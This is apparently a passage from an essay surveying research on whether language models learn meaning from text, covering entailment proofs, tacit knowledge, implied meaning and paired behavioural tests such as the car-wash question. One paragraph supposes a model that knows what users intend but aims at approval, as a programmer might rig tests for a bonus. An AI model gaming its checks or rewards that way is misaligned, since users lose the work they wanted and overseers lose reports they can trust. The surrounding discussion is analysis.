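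In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined how much meaning a learner could work out from such clues. In their model, an assertion is a query about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner can put any such query to an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly, but can make only finitely many queries. The oracle gives the learner far more help than any real collection of code does.

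The learner's task is to "emulate" the meaning of the language by turning every expression into an internal code. A second program, without access to the oracle, must be able to compare two codes and determine whether the expressions have the same value in any given context. The codes only need to support this comparison, so the code for "8" need not have any connection with eight apples.

In a language of simple sums, "2+6" has the value 8 wherever it appears. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if all its expressions have fixed values like this, and they prove that a learner can always emulate such a language. The learner tries strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks an oracle whether each one equals "2+6". The first yes comes at "8", so the learner records the position of "8" in the list. "4+4" leads to the same position and "3+4" to a different one,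 so the learner can compare two expressions by comparing their positions. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

The method fails for some languages in which values vary with context. Here is a simplified version of the example Merrill and colleagues use:

```python
def below_limit():
    return 1000 < M

print(below_limit())
```

M has the same value in every program of the language, but the learner doesn't know what it is. It could be any whole number, or infinity. Other programs have different numbers in place of 1000, and the learner has to work out when `below_limit()` has the same value as `True`.

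Suppose that M is infinite. The learner tries 10, then 1,000, then a million, and the oracle confirms each time that the two values match. If the learner stops there, it has received the same answers it would have received if M were 1,000,001, so it ends up with the same internal codes in both cases. But a program that compares two million with M gives True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,000,001, so the codes must be wrong for one of the two languages. If the learner asks more questions before stopping, the same argument applies with a larger finite M. No program can therefore emulate every language in this family, which is why Merrill and colleagues call the task uncomputable.

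The learner fails because there are infinitely many candidate languages, and some of them agree on everything it has checked so far. Variation with context alone wouldn't cause this failure. If no program used a number above a million, the learner could find out all it needed about M in about 20 queries by repeatedly halving the range. If M couldn't be infinite, the learner could count upwards until the answer changed.

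Someone who could run these programs but couldn't look up M would be no better off, since each run would give them one more True or False. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against learning meaning from text than it first appears, because it describes a limit on learning from finitely many examples, which people also do.

### Plus, quus and "every"

A similar problem appears in Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. A sceptic suggests to someone who has never added a number as large as 57 that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All their past sums fit both rules, even though 68 plus 57 is 125 and 68 quus 57 is 5. Barman and colleagues argue that a finite training record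 likewise doesn't determine a single rule, so a high score on a finite test doesn't establish that a model has learned addition.

Kripke's sceptic was challenging people, though, and most of us believe that people can add. Barman and colleagues think the cases differ because other speakers keep correcting a person, whereas a model under test is scored against a fixed set of answers. That describes a benchmark well, but it is less true of post-training, in which raters and checking programs do correct the model, if only for a while.

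Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for Learning with Language Models*, went further and offered a proof that language models can't learn the meaning of "every". This would matter to anyone who tells a robot to tighten every screw on a door. However, the proof depends on an odd definition of learning. To have learned "every object is blue", a model must give each list of blue objects a probability above some fixed threshold, however long the list. A text predictor multiplies probabilities together, so even if it gives 99% to each next object being blue, a list of 500 blue objects gets less than 1%, and a long enough list will fall below any threshold. But that low probability comes from the list's length, so it doesn't show that the model fails to recognize that everything on the list is blue.

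Nicholas Asher co-wrote both papers, and the later one qualifies the earlier. Barman and colleagues note that a learner can get universal claims right in the long run with at most one change of mind. For example, it can assume that every object is blue and give this up if it meets one that isn't. But they deny that this answers Kripke, since the learner can never be sure that no exception is coming.

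To test what models learn in practice, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, built a small language of logical formulas. They trained a model of 87 million weights, similar to the smallest GPT-2, on equations between formulas, such as one stating that "true and false" has the same value as "false or false". They then used a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a model's internal activity, to judge whether pairs of new formulas had the same value, and it was right 98.8% of the time. When they changed the rules so that a "not" in one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of "true" or "false" in another part, accuracy fell to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The model still learned a good deal about the formulas' meanings, though their dependence on context made them harder to learn.

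The first result also depended on the training data. When Wu and colleagues left out equations of the form a = a, the probe did no better than guessing, apparently because the model had not learned what the equals sign meant.

English is not strongly transparent. "I" and "here" refer to different things depending on who is speaking and where, and replacing one name for a person with another can make some true sentences false. Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. But the negative theorem does not cover English. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they suspect English would be harder to emulate than code. Their standard also allows no mistakes, and no English speaker would meet it either.

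### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about writers, which sentences entail which can be determined from the probabilities of a perfect text predictor.

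The simplest version assumes writers who pick each sentence at random from all those they believe. Everyone who writes "I have two cats" also believes "I have a cat", so they are exactly as likely to write that next as to repeat themselves. Only some of them believe "I have a dog", so that sentence follows less often. For these writers, x entails y exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

where p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y.

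Nobody writes like that, so Merrill and colleagues move to writers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles, giving as much information as they can without wasting words. Such a writer might follow "I have two cats" with "One is orange", but would seldom go on with "I have a cat", because the reader already knows. The test for entailment becomes

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

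where the dollar sign marks the end of the text. The right-hand side compares how often writers say y twice with how often they stop after saying it once. Since the repetition adds no information, this is the going rate for a completely redundant y. If y follows x at the same rate, y must be redundant there too, so x entails it. (In a later erratum, the researchers added that the test can also give a false positive when two sentences nearly contradict each other.)

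In principle, then, someone could find entailments by counting sentences, without knowing what any of them were about, but the amount of text needed grows very quickly with sentence length. Merrill and colleagues estimate that four-word sentences would take about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on, and that ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, because people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row and such cases barely affect the training loss.

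Merrill and colleagues have a more general theorem that doesn't require writers to follow Grice. It assumes only that a difference in what sentences entail always changes the probability of some text. This is easy to accept, since what sentences mean surely affects what people write. But the proof gives no method for finding the entailments and doesn't guarantee that any program could find them.

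In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove a comparable result about a model's internal representations. They assume that hidden concepts generate the text, and they prove that next-token training then leads the model to represent, approximately and up to a linear transformation, the logarithm of each concept's probability given the text so far. Because the theorem assumes these concepts, it shows that a predictor would recover them if text were generated this way, but it doesn't establish that text is generated this way.

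These results are evidence against the claim that form carries no information about meaning, but they don't refute Bender and Koller on their own terms, because entailment is a relation between sentences, not between language and something outside it. Sentences about "water" would presumably entail one another in much the same way on Putnam's planet, where the rivers contain a different liquid, so a learner who knew all the entailments still couldn't tell which liquid they were about. If meaning consists largely in conceptual role, however, entailments are a large part of what there is to learn.

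### The test that worked backwards

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the Gricean test on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Meta's Llama. They took pairs of English sentences that people had labelled for entailment, computed the probabilities in the formula, and checked whether the resulting score separated the entailed pairs from the rest. The score performed well above chance on a range of datasets, and on the broad ones, models that were better at predicting text generally separated the pairs better.

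If writers avoid redundancy, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation, but the models mostly gave entailed sentences higher scores than non-entailed ones. The predicted pattern held only for a few constructions, mainly "and" and "or".

Merrill and colleagues suspected that real writers repeat themselves more than Grice's principles suggest. They searched books, news, Wikipedia and online reviews for sentences already entailed by the previous five. Such sentences made up between 0.2% and 1.9% of the text, depending on the source. They estimated that a writer who always avoided redundancy would produce one less than once in 20,000 sentences. Close to half of the examples repeated something for effect, as when a customer complains of finding a lemon in a beer and then adds that it was not an orange but a lemon. Over a third were summaries or conclusions, such as when a reviewer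 lists everything wrong with the oysters and then concludes that they were disappointing.

People might repeat themselves in case a reader misses something. To test this, the researchers worked out how to adjust the score for such writers. The adjustment should have restored the original direction, but the direction stayed reversed. They think explanations are a more likely cause. When writers give reasons and then state the conclusion that follows, entailed sentences become likely continuations. This account doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently.

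The models may partly explain this result. Language models tend to copy text they have just seen, so they may overestimate how often a sentence repeats. An entailed sentence also often shares words with the one before it, which could raise its probability even if the model doesn't detect the entailment. The experiment is decent evidence that models' probabilities carry some information about entailment, but it gives little support to the proof's explanation of why they do.

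### What one utterance leaves open

Someone who knew every entailment in Mandarin could still fail to understand a particular remark. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can supply it, so a question after dinner may amount to "have chewing gum?" The person across the table knows it means "do *you* have chewing gum?", but someone who reads only the words has to guess.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turn this observation into a bound. They define meaning as what the speaker intends, which is also Bender and Koller's fullest sense of the word. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything else that speaker and listener share. They measure uncertainty in bits: two equally likely meanings leave one bit, and four leave two. The uncertainty about the meaning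 that remains once someone has read the utterance splits into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. The second term is the information about the meaning that the context supplies and the utterance doesn't.

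A language model reading the utterance computes its internal activity from the utterance, so that activity can't contain more information about the speaker's intention than the utterance does. More training data doesn't change this. From here, Cheng and Cotterell's first theorem uses a standard result called Fano's inequality to limit the probability p that any decoder names the right meaning:

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

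Here |ℳ| is the number of possible meanings and H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the decoder is right. Since p appears on both sides, one has to solve for it numerically.

Suppose that there are five possible meanings and that the utterance leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The logarithm of 4 is 2, so the smallest possible error rate e satisfies

$$1.5 = H_2(e) + 2e$$

which gives e ≈ 0.31. No decoder can be right more than about 69% of the time. It reaches that figure if one meaning has a probability of about 69% and the other four share the rest equally. If three meanings have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the uncertainty is also 1.5 bits, but the best guess is right only half the time. The theorem therefore sets a ceiling that the best decoder may fall well short of. If the context supplied 1.4 of the 1.5 bits, the same calculation would put the ceiling for a listener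 who knew it at about 99%.

### Dropped pronouns and paint-chip colours

Cheng and Cotterell tested the first theorem on 904,996 lines of Mandarin television subtitles, each containing one pronoun or a gap where one belonged. The task was to identify which of twelve pronouns was intended. They estimated a ceiling on accuracy of about 93%. A simple baseline that copied the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85%. They then trained small decoders on the internal activity of six models, three of which had also learned from images. None of the decoders did much better than the baseline.

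The baseline's 85% is high largely because only one line in five had a gap. On those lines, guessing "I" was right about a quarter of the time, and the 93% ceiling would correspond to about two-thirds. The models therefore had considerable room to improve on the baseline, but none did. Cheng and Cotterell infer that the rest of the line reveals little about the missing pronoun. This is plausible for short lines of dialogue, but the decoders learned from only about 40,000 lines, of which perhaps 8,000 had a gap, so they may have missed clues that were there.

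The 93% ceiling is also less certain than the theorem behind it. Cheng and Cotterell's estimate counts 13 possible utterances (the twelve pronouns and the gap), but the models process whole sentences. Any clue elsewhere in the sentence, such as a question mark that makes "you" more likely, would raise the true ceiling, so a better model could pass 93% without contradicting the theorem.

Their second theorem covers meanings that vary continuously, such as colours, where the decoder only has to come close. They tested it on 38,975 successful rounds of a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three colour chips. The speaker describes one chip, for example as "darkish red", and the listener picks it out. The models got only the description, and the decoders had to locate the colour in a three-dimensional colour space whose axes each run from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the estimated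 ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and every model scored below it. The listeners had an easier task because they only had to tell one chip from two others.

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion weights, and Cheng and Cotterell accept that the best current systems might come closer to the ceilings. No model can exceed a true ceiling, whatever its size, but the experiments give little evidence of how close a stronger one would get.

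The theorem's more important limit is what it counts as context. Besides the room and the people in it, C includes everything said earlier in the conversation, which a chatbot usually receives. If the user has pasted in the previous twenty lines of the scene, the model has the utterance and some of the context, so the relevant uncertainty is what remains given both. On average, this is no greater than the uncertainty given the utterance alone, and it may be much smaller. Cheng and Cotterell leave the bounds for such richer inputs to future work.

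The theorem also applies to people. A native Mandarin speaker who read one subtitle on a slip of paper would face the same limit as a machine, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand Mandarin. Falling short on such a task is evidence of missing information, not of missing understanding. The theorem does give a reason to distrust fluency, because a model can answer the chewing-gum question just as smoothly when it has guessed the wrong person. A user can often supply the missing facts in the prompt, except where the context includes tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words.

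## Tacit knowledge and what speakers leave unsaid

What people say and write leaves out at least two kinds of knowledge. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but has never written down how, and probably couldn't. Someone who tells a stranded driver that there is a garage round the corner leaves out that it is probably open, but only because the driver can work that out. The passer-by could have added this in a few seconds, while the cyclist's knowledge may never have been in words at all. A model trained on text might therefore cope well with unspoken hints and still lack what experts know from practice.

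### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, started *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this kind of knowledge tacit, and the term is still used. Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that a person can cycle perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how they keep their balance. We recognise a friend at a glance, yet any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

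Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on details while attending to something else. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and if someone repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound, the word gradually loses its meaning. From this he drew the much stronger conclusion that all understanding is tacit, because no statement can settle how it applies to experience. A teacher's instructions, for example, always leave a gap that the pupil must use intelligence to fill.

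If Polanyi is right, nobody understands a text just by storing it. That applies to people as much as to machines, and we can't infer from it what kind of learner can get from storing a text to understanding it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart used a similar view of skill to criticise artificial intelligence. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) argue that beginners at chess follow rules about material and control of the centre, while a master looks at the board and the right move comes to mind. They saw no reason to think that the master's play relies on these rules or any others. This would explain why expert systems disappointed people in the 1980s. Engineers built these programs by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said as if-then rules, so the programs contained only what the specialists could put into words.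 Rousse and Scapini (2026) defend this account of chess in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, but report the psychologist Fernand Gobet's objection that it badly underestimates how much experts analyse and search ahead.

Neural networks learn from cases instead of rules, so the complaint about expert systems doesn't apply to them. The Dreyfus brothers doubted them for another reason. Many rules fit the same examples, as with "plus" and "quus", and the brothers thought a network would need the human brain's size, architecture and socialisation to pick the rules that people find reasonable. Language models share very little of that but still usually pick reasonable rules. The most likely explanation is that they learned what people find reasonable from human writing, a source the brothers didn't consider.

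### Collins's three kinds

Whether text can carry tacit knowledge depends on why the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds, which he says usually occur together.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that you need to be told. His main example comes from physicists trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The laser then failed because the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode was too long and had too much inductance. A group with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. Visitors who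 copied this arrangement could succeed without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation was published only later. Text can therefore convey this kind of knowledge, but only after a delay, during which a model is no worse off than a physicist who only reads.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's ability to balance. Collins thinks science can in principle make it explicit, even though knowing the physics of bicycles doesn't help someone who is learning to ride. A model can learn that physics and a great deal of cycling advice from books, and can pass both on accurately. Neither would teach a person to ride, and there is little reason to expect a robot to be able to ride after only reading them. Robots mostly acquire such skills by imitation and trial and error.

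Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living in that group. Collins contrasts changing gear, which is much the same everywhere, with negotiating traffic, which differs from country to country (quoted in *Troubling the Tacit*, Amidon's 2022 review of his book on the subject). He considers this kind of knowledge the hard case. According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Collins argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, and Dreyfus argued that they would never drive at all, because nobody could lay out the skill as explicit instructions.

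Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic. Dreyfus may well have been right that nobody could write the instructions for driving, but engineers got a long way by training networks on examples instead. Collins claimed only that collective knowledge can't be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", and a car that can drive in one city has a small part of what a resident knows. Even so, both predictions should make us wary of concluding that a machine can't do something because people can't explain how they do it.

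Collins and Thorne make a better case with the way scientists decide what to ignore. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who attacked their standard method. One of them called it professionally done, but they all ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had few achievements, the same small group kept citing each other, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn this sort of judgement mainly by talking to each other in small, closed groups, which don't include language models.

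Some of those reasons do appear in print. A model can learn that hardly anyone cites a journal, and Collins has now published the whole list of reasons. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria this way, but they object that relying on statistics would rule out every new idea, whereas physicists will consider even a wild one if it comes from a colleague they respect. Text most clearly lacks recent, local knowledge, such as whose judgement people trust this year, or what they said over lunch about a result nobody has written up.

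They go too far when they add that language models are at PhD level only in searching the literature and not in original thought. In July 2026, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, recount, someone using Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, in three dimensions. A short calculation confirms it. Mathematics is a favourable case because anyone can check such a result without knowing whom the experts trust. But the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that the people who prompt for such results often can't answer questions about them, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. Chuma and colleagues call this knowledge "rootless", since no human holds it tacitly. (Their remedy is a type of computer memory sold by a company where two of them work.)

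### Know-how in transcripts

A text can also record tacit knowledge without stating it. A transcript of an expert at work shows what the expert did, and a reader may be able to work out a method that the expert never put into words.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to children's mistakes and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 snippets of tutoring, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write out how the experts think. They then gave different guides to groups of about 90 people who had never tutored mathematics, and compared their replies with the experts' on a ten-point scale.

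| Guidance given to novices | Experts' average lead, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without transcripts | 0.48 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from transcripts | −0.09 |

The guide drawn from transcripts did best, and GPT-4o's guide without transcripts did no better than the interviews, so the useful information seems to have come from the experts' behaviour.

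The knowledge the experts had left unsaid was modest, however. Compared with the interview guide, it made the novices' replies more caring but not measurably more useful. The relevant steps told tutors to acknowledge the student's effort and end with encouragement, which the interviewed experts had also mentioned as one of many options. This looks like what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because the experts could have stressed encouragement but didn't think to. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and although Cho and colleagues repeated the analysis with other models as judges, language models may tend to score warm replies higher.

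### Tacit knowledge inside a network

Some philosophers think that networks have tacit knowledge of their own, but they usually mean something different from Polanyi. Martin Davies used the term in 1990 for a state between explicitly knowing a rule and merely conforming to it. A system knows a rule explicitly if the rule is written down somewhere inside it and the system consults it. It merely conforms if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever the cause. It knows the rule tacitly if the rule is not written down but some internal structure corresponds to it and causes the behaviour.

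Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates Davies's conditions with a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". The first condition, that the network's inputs and outputs mean something, is easy to grant. The main condition, causal systematicity, is that one internal mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, whatever its wording. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this condition. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher can alter the mechanism and see whether all the Eiffel Tower answers change together. Finally, sentences with a similar meaning must share some internal property that sends them to the same mechanism.

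Davies thought networks failed this last condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations needn't be identical if they are close enough for the network to process them in the same way. Her evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change mostly carried over to paraphrases without disturbing unrelated facts. She acknowledges that the model was an early one, and that later work found edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the researchers may not have found where the fact was stored.

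Even if Budding is right, this doesn't answer Polanyi's point about what people know but can't say. People can easily say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A network may hold that fact tacitly in Davies's sense without holding any of the knowledge that people can't put into words.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of human-readable rules fully describes a language model. Such a set would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that the models' value must come from the part that rules can't capture.

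The argument uses "expert system" to mean both the rule sets engineers actually wrote and any rule set that could be written. History shows only that the rule sets engineers wrote were weak. Cheng also argues that skill involves many variables which continuously affect one another, and that separate rules can't express this. But physicists write equations for such systems, and computers solve them step by step. A safer conclusion is that models have learnt a good deal that nobody managed to write down as rules. That is enough to defeat the old argument that computers can't acquire knowledge experts can't articulate.

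### Working out what someone means

Grice's principles are part of his explanation of how hearers get from what a speaker says to what the speaker means. Hearers assume that the speaker is cooperating, which involves saying enough, saying what they believe, keeping to the point and being clear. In Grice's own example, a driver says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers "There is a garage round the corner." The answer literally states only where the garage is. It would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. The passer-by could cancel this inference without contradiction by adding "but it may be closed", which is not possible with an entailment.

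In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes co-text, the words around an expression, from full context, which includes the situation and the people in it. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm. Durt denies that language models understand either co-text or context, but he thinks co-text makes up for missing context remarkably well because its patterns come from people using language in real situations. On this view, the garage is an easy case, since books often describe drivers, petrol and helpful strangers. The remark about the paper may be impossible to interpret without the rest of the review.

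Early language models were poor at inferring what speakers leave unsaid. Laura Ruis and colleagues tested models on exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" followed by "I wore gloves", where the task was to decide whether the answer meant yes or no. People got about 86% right. Most models trained only to predict text scored far lower. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better, and by 2023 GPT-4 could match people when prompted to reason through the exchange first.

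Pronoun puzzles have a similar history. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. The computer scientist Terry Winograd devised the example, and in 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such pairs, called Winograd schemas, as an alternative to Turing's. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so a program seemed to need common sense to find it. Winograd had by then long since given up on AI, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus attributed to the field's failure with common sense.

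The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right. By 2019, language models trained on similar puzzles had passed 90%. They might have done so partly through word associations, so researchers built a much larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out puzzles solvable that way. People scored 94% on it, and the best models of the time scored at most 79%. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023, but models have improved too much since then for us to judge current ones by its shortfall. The puzzles no longer give us a reason to say that models lack common sense, but passing them may not show that models have it, since models have read so many similar sentences.

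### Requests and their unstated conditions

People never state all the conditions of a request. Someone who tells an AI agent to delete the old drafts from a shared folder doesn't add that it should keep the only copy of a contract, or leave alone the files that a court has ordered the company to preserve. Even if they added both, other conditions would remain unstated.

Because speakers leave so much unsaid, people have long worried about machines that follow the letter of an instruction. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got his wish. Dreyfus and Dreyfus tell a story, which they call a legend, about an early network that the army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did very well until someone took new photographs. All the training pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and all those without came from a cloudy one, so the network had learnt to detect shadows,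 which was enough to classify the training pictures correctly.

Language models have made one version of this worry much weaker, namely that machines would fail because they couldn't tell what we meant. A chatbot asked how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt won't suggest cutting it out, though that would remove the stain. It was trained on countless requests and the replies that people found helpful, and it usually fills in the obvious conditions without being told.

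But it is possible to know what someone means without aiming at it. A programmer whose bonus depends on passing tests may know that the customer wants working software and rig the tests anyway. A model could likewise represent a user's intent accurately even though its training rewarded something else, such as the user's approval. Good scores on tests of implied meaning are evidence that a model knows what users intend, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what it aims to do.

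OpenAI addresses the aim in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is. An agent that followed the spec would keep the contract when tidying the folder, because the person who asked plainly didn't want to lose it. But the spec describes what OpenAI is trying to build, and only the models' behaviour can show how far it has succeeded.

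Good aims also don't make up for missing facts. If nothing in the folder or the conversation mentions the court order, even a model whose only aim is to do what the user intends has to guess, just as a decoder can't recover a dropped pronoun if the rest of the text doesn't reveal it. A competent colleague would ask before deleting anything. Rousse and Scapini, drawing on later work by Winograd and Fernando Flores, count listening for what is needed and negotiating a shared understanding among such a colleague's skills.

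## Experiments on what models say and do

In February 2026, a question with an unstated condition spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

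Whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away is a good test question because a familiar pattern and the meaning of the request lead to different answers. People usually walk 50 metres, so a system that relied on the distance would say "walk", while one that worked out what washing a car involves would say "drive". Many behavioural experiments on understanding find or build cases like this to see whether a model follows a superficial cue or the meaning.

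In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed, because he had been watching for small movements people made when he reached the right number. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this kind of case in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and argues that AI researchers should adapt the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

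### Washing the car or buying a gift card

Even the right answer to the car-wash question is weak evidence. A model might say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it favours driving whenever anyone asks. Li and colleagues tell these apart with a second question, about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Walking is now the sensible answer. They score a model on both questions together:

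$$\text{selectivity} = P(\text{drive} \mid \text{car needed}) - P(\text{drive} \mid \text{car not needed})$$

A model that gets both right every time scores 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 0.

They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios this way, and the two scenarios in each pair usually differ by only a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the answer because a person can carry a lamp. They asked ten models each question seven times. The table shows how often some of the models chose the more cautious option, such as driving, when an unstated condition required it and when nothing did.

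| | Condition applies | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have come top with a perfect score on an ordinary test, which would include only the first kind of question. It came fourth on the paired score because it often applied conditions that weren't there. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The comparison with humans is a little unfair to the models, since Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four out of five raters agreed. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested.

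Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly in seven models with public weights, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is right at every distance, so a model that treated the car's presence as essential would favour driving throughout. Instead, each model's preference for walking fell as the distance grew, along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the whole curve towards driving, but the six models that failed the original question only switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models seem to have weighed the need for the car against the distance, when that need should have decided the answer on its own. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and might have done better if they could.

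### Languages that nobody speaks

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked for successes that surface patterns couldn't explain, whereas the car-wash experiments look for failures. They described invented languages to models in plain English, gave no examples, and asked for text in those languages. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so correct output would look nothing like ordinary writing. The researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five systems: GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo 2, and a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained only to predict text.

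One group of prompts listed pairs of letters that hardly ever occur in English. When the prompt asked for an ordinary English story, these pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical GPT-4o story. When the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, their share rose to 57%, so GPT-4o was not just repeating whatever the prompt contained. OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. Llama hardly used the pairs in either case, and the difference between its two sets of stories could easily be due to chance.

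Another rule required the models to pair each main verb with a second, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw". Nearby words in real text are usually related, so this rule goes against what a text predictor has learned. When a stricter version required the second verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first, all five models chose less closely related verbs. They also marked fewer verbs correctly, perhaps because they had more to keep track of.

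The hardest tasks were translations between invented systems, with about 15 rules to follow at once. In the first system, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copied "-qw" across would have moved a past event into the future. All five AI systems came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly. Another task replaced most of the letters with numbers and punctuation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median scores were 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for both OLMo and Llama.

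Beating random strings is weak evidence, because a model could do it by copying fragments of the prompt. The exact matches are much better evidence, since a model wouldn't satisfy 15 rules by luck. The models are also unlikely to have seen the answers before. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated documents.

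Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They set out to refute the claim that models can never get beyond surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, and a few clear exceptions are enough to do that. The models' failures are harder to interpret, because a model might represent a rule correctly and still be unable to produce the output. Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models follow such rules reliably, that they reason, or that they understand as people do. The experiment also has no bearing on whether the models intend to communicate anything, which was part of what Bender and colleagues denied when they introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot".

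### New names and larger numbers

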